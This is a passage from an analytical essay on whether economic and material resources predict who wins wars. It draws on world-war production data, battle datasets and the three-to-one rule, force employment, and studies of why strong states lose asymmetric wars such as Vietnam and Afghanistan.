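Richard Overy objects that explaining the war's outcome by output leaves no room for moral, political, technical and organisational factors that might have gone otherwise. Broadberry and Harrison reply that by 1914 leadership and morale were problems both sides could solve. They argue that armies of millions took appalling losses for years without disintegrating, so the numbers of men and the volume of supplies decided the outcome. This is plausible for the later years of each war, but less so for 1940, when Germany defeated France, a major power, in six weeks.

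Niall Ferguson accepts that the Allies had an overwhelming economic advantage in the First World War and asks why they took so long to win. He blames mismanagement by the Allies and calls their superiority "an advantage squandered". If he is right, the economic balance predicted the winner well but was a poor predictor of the war's length and death toll.

Harrison gives strategy a large role. He attributes the early Axis victories to surprise, speed and fighting skill, and says that military failures, more than economic weakness, kept Germany and Japan from finishing the war while they were ahead. He argues that if the Allies survived the opening offensives, they would win because of their economic advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that the Axis had a 30% chance of winning quickly and the Allies had a 95% chance of winning any longer war. The Allies' overall chance would then have been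 about 67%, much lower than the GDP ratios seem to imply.

Strategy also determined the GDP ratios, because it determined which countries fought. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, when the two were still trading partners, and declared war on the United States that December, days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The American economy was decisive partly because Germany and Japan, which had smaller economies, chose to fight the United States. Without these decisions, the coalition with more than twice the Axis's output might not have existed.

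In *How the War Was Won* (2015), the historian Phillips O'Brien argues that Allied air and sea power did most to defeat Germany and Japan, by preventing them from making equipment or destroying it before it reached a battlefield. Production figures alone cannot settle whether he is right. German output of combat aircraft rose from 11,600 in 1942 to 34,100 in 1944 despite the bombing, but it might have risen further without it, and the total counts an aircraft the same whether or not it had fuel and a trained pilot. Resources are still important in O'Brien's account, since bombers and fleets are among the most expensive things a state can buy, but he disputes that one can infer the result from the two sides' factory output.

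Even if economics did decide both wars, the finding may not carry over to other periods. Broadberry and Harrison think 1914–45 was unique. Before 1914, most people were too poor, and most governments too inefficient, to put half of national income into a war. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have let any country that is either rich or large acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars. Two wars are also a very small sample, and many of the same states fought in both, a generation apart.

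### What a coalition is worth

Researchers usually measure a coalition's strength by adding up its members' resources. The sum tends to overstate what the members bring, because a victory benefits even those that contributed little, so each would like the others to do more of the fighting. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analysed alliances in this way in 1966.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose four states fight a fifth, all five are equally strong, and each values victory at v. A state that commits g units of effort gives up g² ÷ 2 in value, so each added unit takes away more than the last. The coalition's chance of winning is G ÷ (G + E), where G is its total effort and E is the opponent's. This is Tullock's formula with m = 1.

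One more unit of effort from any member raises the coalition's chance by E ÷ (G + E)². A member that considers only its own interest stops when the cost of the next unit equals its own gain, which gives g = vE ÷ (G + E)². The four together commit

G = 4vE ÷ (G + E)²

and by the same reasoning the opponent commits

E = vG ÷ (G + E)²

Dividing one equation by the other gives (G ÷ E)² = 4, so G is twice E. The coalition has four times the opponent's resources but makes only twice the effort, so its chance of winning is 67%. If each member also counted the benefit to its three partners, the coalition would make four times the effort and its chance would be 80%. A capability index gives the same ratio of resources in both cases.

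In the First World War, the Allies together had between 2.9 and 4.6 times the GDP of the Central Powers, but over the whole war they mobilised only 1.6 times as many soldiers and made fewer guns. Free-riding explains only part of this gap. Many of the Allies were too poor to mobilise much, and the United States arrived late. Broadberry and Harrison also found that countries far from the main theatre mobilised a smaller share of their men, even when they were rich. Distance makes it harder to send troops and easier to leave the fighting to others.

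Partners can also make each other stronger. In the Second World War the United States gave Britain and the Soviet Union equipment, vehicles, fuel and food free of charge, and Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting against Germany. The goods sent to the Red Army added more to Allied strength than they would have if they had stayed in the United States. In both wars the members of the German-led coalition cooperated little economically, so adding up their resources probably overstated their effective strength more than it did that of the Allies.

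This division of labour was efficient but very unequal. About 25 million of the Second World War's 55 million premature deaths were in the Soviet Union. Broadberry and Harrison point out that Allied aid mainly saved American and British lives by keeping the Russians in the war, and that the Russians felt this deeply. Coalition members that bear unequal losses may leave before the war ends. Russia left the First World War in 1917–18 and Italy changed sides in the Second in 1943, so each coalition lost part of its initial total before the fighting stopped.

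## What battle records show about numbers, skill and organisation

The two world wars give researchers only two outcomes to explain, but they contain thousands of battles. Battle records also give the number of soldiers present, so researchers don't have to guess how much of a state's population and industry reached the front. If numbers decide fights, the effect should be easier to see by comparing battles than by comparing whole countries.

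### Where the figures come from

Most battle statistics go back to Trevor Dupuy, whose Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) compiled a data set for the US Army that is now known as CDB90. For each battle, it lists both sides' troops, weapons and casualties, and the compilers' judgements of factors such as surprise and morale. It counts tanks and guns but doesn't record how good they were.

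The early versions were full of mistakes. As Biddle and Long recount, military historians checked 159 entries from eight randomly chosen battles in 1984 and judged 67% wrong and another 18% questionable. The Army corrected the data twice, but a 1997 review still found that 48 of 419 twentieth-century entries counted the same fighting more than once. Biddle and Long removed the duplicates, which left 381 battles, then compared 33 entries with official histories and found that six were off by 20% or more.

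They argue that such errors make real relationships harder to detect but do not create false ones. This is true if the errors are random, but not if, for instance, beaten generals exaggerated the size of the force that beat them and the compilers copied their figures. Numerical superiority would then look more decisive than it was.

CDB90 also covers a narrow set of armies. Its 381 battles come from only 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century, and 85% of them involve the United States, Germany or Israel. The Dupuy Institute, HERO's successor, has built a larger collection from the same original material. According to the institute, one of HERO's directors estimated that each battle took three working days to compile, which helps to explain why so few people have built a new dataset from scratch.

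Kathryn Cochran and Stephen Long built their Loss-Exchange Ratio Database from scratch, using reference works and more than 70 books from university presses. It covers nearly a thousand battles from wars with more than two participants between 1816 and 1990. A loss-exchange ratio is one side's casualties divided by the other's, so a lower ratio is better for that side. The ratio shows differences between victories that a list of winners does not. The United States in the Gulf War of 1991 and the Soviet Union in its war against Finland in 1939–40 both count as winners, but the American ratio was below 0.03 and the Soviet one above 5.

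### The three-to-one rule

According to an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. In the US Army's version, three to one gives the attacker an even chance of success. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) tests this on engagements between roughly division-sized forces from 1904 to 1991. The last column leaves out attacks the compilers classed as limited, such as a probe by one battalion of a much larger force.

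| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, all engagements (number) | Attacker won, limited attacks removed (number) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% (2) | 0% (2) |
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% (9) | 25% (8) |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% (77) | 52% (62) |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% (150) | 62% (133) |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% (123) | 66% (108) |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% (56) | 80% (49) |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% (53) | 83% (48) |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% (48) | 70% (40) |
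| 3.50–3.98 | 77% (30) | 76% (29) |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% (66) | 73% (55) |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% (17) | 88% (17) |
| 8.20–17.87 | 100% (22) | 100% (17) |
| Over 56 | not listed | 100% (2) |

The institute gives the total for all engagements as 672, but the rows it lists add up to 653. The full set is probably safer to rely on than the set that leaves out limited attacks. At odds below 2.5 to 1, the institute removed 55 engagements as limited attacks, and nearly all of them were failures. Some were probes that nobody expected to succeed, but a compiler may also be more likely to call an attack limited if it failed.

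Either way, the Army's version of the rule is wrong for forces of this size. Attackers won more than half the time when they had barely more troops than the defender, and their success rate did not jump at three to one.

The best defence of the rule is that it was meant for the point of attack, not the whole force. Beckley describes the usual planning assumption as three to one locally or 1.5 to one across a theatre of war. A commander with 1.5 times the enemy's troops can thin out quiet sectors to have three times as many where he attacks, and divisional totals would not show this concentration. But planners have not kept to one definition, and a ratio cannot be tested against historical records unless it is clear what it compares. The Dupuy Institute points out that an Army manual, FM 6-0, lists "minimum historical planning ratios" without making clear whether they refer to men, firepower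 or overall combat power.

Attackers with more troops won more often, but their success rate rose slowly with the ratio of attackers to defenders. Attackers won 39% of engagements when outnumbered, 63% with between one and three times the defender's troops, and 74% with more than three times as many. Between the 1.00–1.49 and 4.06–5.87 bands, the ratio roughly quadruples and the success rate goes from 55% to 65%. If the odds of winning had risen in proportion to the ratio, as they do in Tullock's formula when m is 1, the success rate would have reached about 83%. Commanders probably gather their biggest forces against the strongest positions, which would lower the success rate at high ratios.

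Force ratios also predicted the winner hardly better than always picking the attacker. If every engagement that the attacker failed to win counts as a win for the defender, the larger side won 66% of engagements and the attacker won 63%.

### Equal numbers, unequal losses

Some armies did much better than others with the same numbers. The Dupuy Institute's figures for division-level attacks around Kursk in 1943 include 12 Soviet and 21 German attacks at close to even numbers. The Soviets lost 3.9 men for each German when they attacked and 3.7 when they defended. The Germans came out ahead by about four to one in both cases, so the advantage of the defence cannot explain the difference.

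Biddle attributes such gaps to force employment. He uses the term "modern system" for a set of interdependent methods that protect troops from modern firepower.

Cover, such as ditches, woods and folds in the ground, comes in small patches, so large formations must split into small groups. Each group has to find its own way forward under a junior leader who can no longer wait for orders. Where the cover runs out, some soldiers and guns fire at the defenders to keep their heads down while others move. Infantry, tanks and artillery also have to work together, because each is vulnerable to threats that another can deal with. Tanks, for example, need infantry to clear out soldiers hiding with anti-tank weapons.

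Defenders use the same methods, but they also need depth, because a single strong line is useless once the enemy is through it. A series of positions many kilometres deep slows the attackers until reserves from the rear can reach the threatened place.

In an invented example, two battalions of 600 men attack. The unskilled one exposes half its men to fire and the skilled one exposes a twentieth. If the defender's weapons hit 20% of exposed men, the unskilled battalion loses 60 men and the skilled one loses 6. If better weapons hit 40%, losses rise by 60 to 120 in the unskilled battalion and by 6 to 12 in the skilled one. So Biddle expects a material advantage to matter a great deal against an army that lacks these skills and much less against one that has them.

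This is a more useful claim than "skill matters", because it predicts when an index should work. It also fits the Gulf War, in which the Americans had far better technology and the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly. An index would have correctly predicted the winner, but the same technology might have achieved much less against a more skilful army.

### Biddle's tests and a larger one

Biddle examined battles whose outcomes differed from what numbers and technology would predict. In March 1918, German infantry with hardly any tanks broke through the British front after years of stalemate in the trenches. In July 1944, three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen after a huge air bombardment and stalled in a deep German defence. In a computer simulation of a Gulf War tank battle, American losses rose sharply when he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes without changing either side's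 weapons.

These cases are good evidence that force employment can outweigh materiel, but Biddle chose them, so they can't show how often it does. His statistical results are less clear-cut. Beckley reports that several material indicators did not predict casualty ratios in Biddle's data, but one material factor, the number of defenders per kilometre of front, significantly affected how much ground attackers gained.

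Beckley also thinks the casualty test was unfair. A casualty ratio measures how well soldiers fight man for man, and there is little reason to expect soldiers in a larger army to fight better. Poor, populous states often rely on mass because they cannot afford quality. He cites a Finnish saying that one Finn is worth ten Russians, which leaves the question of what to do about the eleventh. This objection seems right, because an army can have a terrible casualty ratio and still win through its size.

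Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz ran a broader test in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They measured success by victory or defeat instead of casualties, and coded how far the armies in each battle applied the modern system. Armies that did so were more likely to win, even after allowing for numbers and technology. But Grauer and Horowitz picked battles that had proved decisive, and knowing the result makes it hard to judge an army's tactics fairly, since an advance may look clumsy only because it failed.

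Forecasters cannot look up an army's tactical skill the way they can look up GDP. According to the summary of Biddle's book in The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he considered the record of predictions based on force employment poor as well.

### Schooling, coups and culture

Biddle and Long judged tactics indirectly, using traits of a country that might produce good tactics and that researchers can measure before a war. These included schooling, the majority religion as a rough sign of culture, and whether the country had had more coups than its opponent in the previous five years, as a sign of bad relations between soldiers and civilians.

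Numbers, weapons and democracy together explained only 4% of the variation in casualty ratios across 223 battles. Adding schooling, coups and culture raised this to 42%. Without the cultural variables, it fell to 8%, so most of the improvement depended on culture.

But these cultural categories are close to being labels for particular armies. One of the two most influential, Protestant or Catholic attackers against Buddhist, Confucian or Shinto defenders, consists of the United States against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951. The other covers Israel against Arab forces between 1948 and 1982. Biddle and Long acknowledge that something about these states made a large difference and that it may not have been culture.

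The attacker's share of the troops had no significant effect on casualty ratios in any of Biddle and Long's regressions. If anything, larger attacking forces lost more men for each man the defenders lost, contrary to what Lanchester's square law implies. This is compatible with the institute's table, which concerns who won, because a large army can take a position that a small one could not and still lose more men than the defenders. Biddle and Long mention two studies that used victory as the outcome and found a bigger role for material superiority.

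Their result is also only weak evidence that numbers have no effect on losses, because they themselves argue that errors in the data can hide a real effect. When Cochran and Long analysed whole wars with their newer data, states with more material capabilities did have better loss ratios. That finding was statistically significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis but only at the 10% level in another. Democracy had no statistically significant effect on loss ratios.

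### Does wealth buy skill?

Beckley used the same 223 battles and found that schooling and culture were no longer significant once the regression included income per head. The link between wealth and casualty ratios also held when he kept only one battle per month for each pair of states, and when he analysed whole wars between two states.

His explanation is that an army draws on the economy behind it. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the Soviet army kept its tanks in storage and brought them out once or twice a year for exercises. Crews with more reliable tanks could practise more, so what looks like superior skill in battle may start with better engines. Civilian equipment also helps. In 1973, Israeli milk trucks carried ammunition across the Suez Canal. Harrison calls it somewhat puzzling that wealth explains so much of how far countries mobilised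 in the world wars, since this seems to leave little room for leadership, organisation and morale.

Beckley's statistical case for economic development is less secure than it first appears. Adding income raised the share of variation explained only from 42% to 46%, and income mostly accounted for variation that the other variables had already explained. His diagnostics imply that those variables account for about 89% of the variation in relative income, so his estimate of income's separate effect rests on the remaining 11%. When he measured development by energy use or steel production per head instead, its effect disappeared once he included culture in the regression, and the two cultural categories became significant again.

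So we can't really tell from these battles whether Israel did well because it was richer than its neighbours or for some other reason, since it was richer in almost every battle in the data. To separate these explanations, we would need many battles between rich states with bad armies and poor states with good ones, and there are few.

Some cases suggest that skill can change when wealth does not. Beckley himself describes how German commanders examined their army's faults after beating Poland in 1939 and reorganised it before attacking France the following May. Germany cannot have become much richer in those eight months. The Americans in Italy in 1943–44 came from a richer country than the Germans they were fighting, yet according to The Dupuy Institute they won only 43% of their attacks at odds between 1.2 and 2 to 1. In the whole database, attackers with between one and two times the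 defender's troops won 57%. Italy's mountains may explain some of that gap, but greater wealth clearly did not make attacking easy for the Americans.

When Beckley controlled for income, countries that had had more coups than their opponents still did worse in battle. This fits Narang and Talmadge's finding that coup-proofed armies lose more wars.

The most plausible reading is that wealth makes a skilled army affordable and politics determines whether a government wants one. Biddle's methods require junior officers who act on their own initiative, and a ruler who fears his officers has good reason not to train them to do so. A forecaster should probably start from income per head, which is easy to find, and then rate states that have politicised their armies lower.

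### Armies that mistreat their own soldiers

Many states recruit soldiers from ethnic groups that they treat badly, and capability indices leave this out. Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) measures it with a coefficient of military inequality. Each group scores 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it has violently repressed them. The coefficient is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's share of the army. If 60% of soldiers come from groups treated as full citizens, 30% from groups that face discrimination and 10% from violently repressed groups, the army scores (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.25.

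He compared armies in 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. More unequal armies tended to have worse casualty ratios and more mass desertion and defection. They were also more likely to post units behind their own lines to shoot soldiers who fled. CINC counts all soldiers equally, including those who desert and those assigned to stop them.

This may also help to explain why some armies never adopt the modern system. Soldiers who disperse and move under cover can easily hide or surrender because their officers cannot see them. Commanders who distrust their men will want to keep them bunched together, which makes them more vulnerable to modern firepower.

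Like income and coups, inequality can be observed before a war starts, so it could improve forecasts. But governments that repress minorities may well purge their officers too, so the effect of inequality is hard to separate from the effect of coup-proofing.

### From battles back to wars

Even a perfect theory of battles would not predict who wins wars, because a side can lose ground and still get something it needs more. At St Vith in December 1944, American defenders lost the town but delayed the German offensive, and Biddle and Long point out that both sides could claim some success. In 1979 China won the fighting around Lang Son in northern Vietnam, but the Vietnamese had inflicted such heavy losses that China decided not to go on to Hanoi.

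The battles on record are also an unrepresentative sample. The Dupuy Institute's division-level database has 752 engagements, of which 576 come from the Second World War. By the institute's count, only ten of those 576 took place before 1943, so the database leaves out almost all the fighting from the years when Germany and Japan were winning against opponents with greater resources. According to the institute, an Australian researcher's larger collection has 20 battles from the Korean War, all from 1950, when the front moved up and down the peninsula, and attackers won all 20. If he had sampled 1952 instead, when the two sides were dug in, the result would surely have been different.

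Across that collection, which runs from antiquity to 2008, attackers won 66% of about 1,600 battles. Attackers usually choose the time and place, and they can call off an attack that looks hopeless before it becomes a battle. The selection effect that distorts the record of wars therefore also distorts the record of battles.

In the summer of 1943, the Soviet Union was losing nearly four men for every German lost in even fights, but it was winning the war because it could replace its losses and Germany could not. Battle records explain why Soviet losses were so high, but the reserves that made victory possible appear in national statistics of population and production.

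## Why much stronger states lose to weak opponents

States with ten times their opponent's resources have failed to win nearly three in ten of their wars since 1800, and about half of those since 1950. Such states should almost never lose if reserves decide long wars, as they did between Germany and the Soviet Union.

### Which wars count as lopsided

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as asymmetric if the ratio was still at least five to one, or ten to one before the halving. His 2005 book of the same name keeps this threshold and extends the data to 2003.

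The ten-to-one threshold is less extreme than it sounds because the measure multiplies population by troops. A state qualifies if it has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent. If it led by the same margin on everything CINC counts, its capability ratio would be only about 0.76. The list therefore includes moderately uneven wars as well as ones that looked hopeless for the weaker side.

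The measure also leaves out wealth. It rates China as stronger than Britain and France in the Second Opium War of 1856–60, and the Arab states as stronger than Israel in 1967, so both wars count as victories for the weak. But Beckley's net resources measure is meant to predict outcomes like these, and they reveal little about how a poor guerrilla movement can outlast a superpower.

For most wars on the list, the ratio is an assumption. The book classes 52 of the 377 wars since 1800 as asymmetric and another 141, including the colonial wars, as probably asymmetric. The assumption is safe enough for Britain's wars against the Ashanti, but without measured ratios the list can't show whether a state fifty times stronger than its opponent does better than one ten times stronger.

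In the book's breakdown by half-century, the stronger side won 141 of 198 wars, or 71%. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong, so this figure is defined differently from the success rates given so far. That makes sense if the question is whether strong states get what they want, but it makes the recent record look worse, because more interstate wars have ended in draws since 1945.

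### Matching and mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the strong side lost these wars because it chose the wrong strategy for its opponent. He divides strategies into direct ones, which try to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which mostly try to break the enemy's will. The indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare for a weak side and what he calls barbarism, the systematic harming of civilians and prisoners, for a strong one. He also counts bombing campaigns as barbarism if they continue after they have proved militarily useless.

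| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong | Iraq's army in 1991 |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak | American sweeps for guerrillas in South Vietnam |
| Barbarism or bombing | Direct defence | Weak | American bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong | British camps in the South African War, 1899–1902 |

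When both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can bring its larger force to bear. When they use opposite approaches, the weak side avoids the fight it would lose, and the war drags on until the strong side tires of it. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to feed and inform them. They also have to leave their farms and families in territory the enemy controls, so an enemy prepared to attack those families can defeat the guerrillas. In the Boer War, as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British camps.

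The stronger side won 116 of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach (77%), but only 8 of the 22 in which they used opposite approaches (36%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, because the second group has only 22 wars, the stronger side's true win rate in such wars could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.

The theory also leaves most upsets unexplained. The strong side failed in 49 of these 173 wars, and in 35 of those the approaches matched, so the theory predicted that the strong side would win. Always picking the stronger side would have been right in 72% of the wars. Picking the weak side whenever the approaches were opposite would have raised that only to 75%, and it requires knowing both sides' strategies, which nobody can be sure of before a war starts.

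Knowing the result may also have influenced the coding. Arreguín-Toft read the history of each war and judged which strategies the two sides had used. About a fifth of the wars involved more than one combination of strategies. If the combination changed over time, he used the last one, which was in use when one side won. If several ran side by side, he judged which mattered most. He says he coded Vietnam as a case of opposite approaches because a direct attack on guerrillas decided the contest, a judgement nobody could have made in 1965.

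Oddly, the list of cases at the end of the article classifies Vietnam, Soviet Afghanistan, French Algeria and French Indochina as wars of matching approaches, and the published totals agree with the list. So four of the most famous guerrilla victories count against the theory in its own statistics. Reclassifying all four as wars of opposite approaches would give the weak side 18 wins in 26 such wars, or 69%. Arreguín-Toft probably did not bend the data to fit his argument, but the results depend heavily on a few uncertain judgements.

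If his account of why the weak win is right, wars of opposite approaches should last longer than wars of matching ones. They did, but the averages differ between the article and the book. The article gives 4.9 years for opposite approaches and 2.7 for matching ones, while the book gives 2.3 and 1.6. Some wars also did not fit the pattern. Russia's war against the Murids of the Caucasus counts as a case of matching approaches, so it should have ended quickly. It lasted 29 years, and Russia won only after felling much of Chechnya's forest.

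### Why strong states win less often than they did

Arreguín-Toft attributes much of the decline in strong states' success to the military models each side adopted. After 1945, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built mechanised armies to fight each other in Europe. Insurgents from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong, who had won China through a long guerrilla war. As a result, strong states more often fought guerrillas with armies built for a European war.

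The share of wars with opposite approaches rose, but not by enough to explain the change in how often the strong side won. The last column below shows how often the strong side would have won if it had kept winning 77% of wars with matching approaches and 36% of wars with opposite ones, and only the mix of approaches had changed.

| Wars that began in | Won by the stronger side | Wars with opposite approaches | Expected strong-side wins from strategy alone |
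|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% | 74% |
| 1850–1899 | 79% | 10% | 73% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% | 70% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 21% | 68% |

Strategy alone predicts a fall of about six percentage points, but the actual fall was 39. Arreguín-Toft concedes in a note that nationalism, hostility to colonial rule and superpower interference must explain some of the trend. By this calculation, these and other factors would have to explain most of it.

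Colonial wars seem to account for the largest part of the decline in the strong side's win rate. The article lists 44 wars that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded outcome. Nine of them were struggles for independence from European powers, and the Europeans won only the one in Kenya. The strong side won 20 of the other 35, or 57%. For 1800 to 1849, a rough sorting of the list gives 20 campaigns by Europeans and Americans against peoples in Asia, Africa, the Americas and the Caucasus, and the strong side won 19 of them. It won nine of the dozen other wars of those years, or 75%. Without colonial wars, the strong side's win rate fell from 75% to 57%, and with so few cases a gap of that size could easily be chance.

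Colonial wars may be special, but as Arreguín-Toft points out, that does not make the index a better predictor of who wins them. Britain and France could conquer large parts of Africa in the nineteenth century but could not hold them in the twentieth, although in both centuries they had far more of everything an index measures. By the twentieth century, more of their subjects were willing to fight, and the public at home was willing to sacrifice less to stop them.

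### Fighting for survival and fighting for less

Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the imbalance of power itself creates an imbalance of resolve. A weak country invaded by a great power may cease to exist if it loses, while the great power will survive whatever happens. According to the paper's abstract, the war therefore gets no automatic priority over the strong state's other aims, and it uses up money, people and political support that those aims require.

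Domestic opposition does not matter if the stronger state wins quickly. In a slow war, critics at home start to question its purpose, and casualties, taxes and conscription bring them more support. The weaker side can win without defeating the stronger side's army if it keeps fighting until the other government decides that the war is not worth continuing. Mack thought this also applied to dictatorships, where the opposition would come from rival members of the elite instead of voters.

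In such a war, more troops and better weapons help the strong side only if they shorten the war, which they may not do against people who hide among civilians. Suppose the strong side has a 20% chance of giving up each year. Its chance of lasting long enough to win is 64% if it needs two years, but 17% if it needs eight.

Arreguín-Toft has three objections to Mack. First, strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake, because they believe that one defeat will lead to others. Britain fought the Boers partly because it thought its hold on India depended on the sea route around the Cape. Second, Mack doesn't explain why some lopsided wars end in weeks while others last a decade. Third, if the imbalance of power determines resolve, strong states should not have started losing more often while that imbalance stayed the same.

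The last two objections are convincing. If all strong states are irresolute, it is hard to explain how they won 71% of the wars. But the objections mostly show that resolve and strategy have to be combined. Guerrilla warfare prolongs a war, which helps the weak side only if the other side is likely to tire first. Arreguín-Toft accepts this and presents his theory as explaining when Mack's mechanism operates.

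Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) adds that the strong side's chances depend on what it wants. A state can seize territory or overthrow a government by force alone, but it needs the opponent's compliance to make a government abandon its allies or a population obey new rulers. Sullivan studied interventions by major powers against weaker opponents since 1945. The major powers were much more likely to succeed when force alone could secure their aim. When they needed compliance, the outcome depended more on how much each side was willing to suffer, as in Rosen's model.

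Whether an aim can be achieved by force or requires the weaker side's consent is more useful to a forecaster than resolve, because governments usually announce their aims before they fight. The distinction isn't always clear, since a state that achieves an aim by force may then adopt one that requires consent. But a forecaster can still ask whether the stronger side could get what it wants if the weaker side never agreed to anything, which capability indices don't measure.

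### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The United States had about ten times as many of each. Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by its troops, adds small contributions from allies, halves the American side's total and gets a ratio of 53 to 1.

The 53 to 1 ratio compares the resources each side had. At the peak of its involvement, the United States had about 540,000 troops in Vietnam, roughly twice the size of the North's whole army in 1965. That comparison leaves out South Vietnam's army, the southern guerrillas and the growth of the North's forces during the war, but it is still much closer to the actual contest than 53 to 1. Arreguín-Toft replies that the resources a state could have used are what matter. This is right for explaining why the result was surprising,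 but not for explaining the result itself, because troops kept in Germany did not fight in Vietnam.

He divides the American war in Vietnam into four roughly simultaneous contests. American units destroyed North Vietnamese regulars so effectively in open battle that Hanoi shifted more of its effort to guerrilla warfare. The bombing of the North failed to make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South, and it strengthened popular support for the communist government. The US Army's large sweeps against guerrillas relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed many civilians and turned villagers against the troops. The Phoenix programme seriously damaged the guerrillas' organisation by targeting its leaders for capture or assassination.

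By his account, the United States won two of these contests and lost two, and it had defeated the North militarily by 1969. It then fought for four more years before leaving. Hanoi had cut back its operations and was waiting for American opinion to force a withdrawal.

Sullivan's distinction fits this war well. The United States wanted the government in Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency and South Vietnam to become a viable state. Both aims depended on what Vietnamese people chose to do. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1966 that the United States did not aim to destroy or overthrow the Hanoi government. Conquering the North would have required less consent, but Washington feared that an invasion would bring China into the war. McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching the North's breaking point, if there was one, would mean something close to genocide.

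Mack's theory fits the Vietnam War less neatly. If Washington did not intend to destroy North Vietnam, the North was not strictly fighting for survival, and Arreguín-Toft attributes its resolve to nationalism and anger at the bombing. American leaders also did not treat the war as a minor matter, since they thought their credibility everywhere depended on it. But Mack was right about how the war would end for the Americans. Public opinion turned against it, and they withdrew without having been defeated on the battlefield.

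South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional offensive with tanks and artillery. American troops had left two years earlier, so the ratio of 53 to 1 no longer described the two sides that were fighting.

### Afghanistan, twice

The Soviet Union had nearly twenty times Afghanistan's population when it invaded in December 1979. It seldom kept much more than 100,000 soldiers there, out of armed forces of several million. It first sent four understrength divisions of reservists, who had outdated equipment and were trained for large operations on open ground. According to Arreguín-Toft, the army changed its doctrine, technology, training and troops almost completely over the next ten years, but it still lost the war.

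The Soviet war in Afghanistan is hard to explain if strong states lose because democracies are squeamish. The Soviet government controlled its press and did not face voters, and the war left half of Afghanistan's civilians dead or refugees. Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism should defeat guerrillas. But many of the refugees went to Pakistan, where the guerrillas also had bases and received foreign weapons, so Soviet brutality did not deprive the guerrillas of sanctuary.

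The American war, from 2001 to 2021, was even more lopsided. The United States had about 14 times Afghanistan's population and an economy well over a thousand times as large. It overthrew the Taliban government within about two months, using air power, special forces and the Taliban's Afghan enemies. It could do this without the Taliban's consent, but its next aim, a stable Afghan state that could defend itself, required a great many Afghans to cooperate.

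Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, attribute the defeat in Afghanistan to the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan. The United States had other interests in Pakistan and could not destroy the group there, so the Taliban survived, returned and overthrew a weak Afghan government. They add that two decades of security assistance and billions of dollars in equipment and training did not produce an Afghan army that could win. Counting American aid as part of the Afghan government's capabilities would have made an index's forecast worse.

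The Soviet-backed government in Kabul lasted about three years after Soviet troops withdrew and fell after Moscow stopped its aid. The American-backed government fell while American troops were still leaving. A researcher who scored each war on the day the last foreign soldier left would have called the first undecided and the second a defeat. Yet both governments depended on foreign money, and both lost to opponents that had survived across the same border.

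The end date also matters for Arreguín-Toft's data. His book includes Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003 in the overall total but not in the breakdown by half-century, and the difference between the two implies that he scored both as victories for the strong. He is more cautious in the text. He describes the Taliban waiting in Pakistan for American-backed forces to weaken, and he writes that the United States will certainly fail to build democracies in Afghanistan and Iraq if it keeps to its current strategy. This was a good forecast for Afghanistan, made 16 years in advance. Iraq is harder to judge, partly because the United States changed its strategy in 2007.

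### Could the strong have won?

Defenders of material indices can point out that in all three wars, the United States or the Soviet Union stopped fighting when it could have continued. Neither country ran out of soldiers or money, and either could have sent several times as many troops. On this view, the index correctly measured their capabilities, and they decided that winning was not worth the effort.

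But strong states often lose by stopping short of victory, so a forecast that assumes full effort will overestimate how often they win. It is also unclear how much more effort victory would have taken. Friedman (2013), in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, argues that governments at war differ from a gambler at a slot machine because each year's fighting can bring the end closer even if nothing visible changes. Suppose an insurgency will collapse after somewhere between one and ten years of pressure, with each number equally likely. At the start, the expected wait is 5.5 years. If it has not collapsed after five, the expected wait is three more. A government could therefore have good reason to become more optimistic while it keeps failing, and one that leaves will never know whether it was a year from success. The United States may have been able to win in Vietnam, as some say,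 but the war's record can't prove it.

No Vietnamese or Afghan force could threaten Washington or Moscow. The United States lost in Vietnam but remained the richest country in the world, and its superiority protected it even though it could not secure a friendly government in Saigon. Most weak opponents that win do so by making a foreign power leave. In a civil war, the weak side can go further because it is already inside the state it is fighting. In Cuba, Fidel Castro's rebels defeated a much stronger army in 1959 and took over the country.

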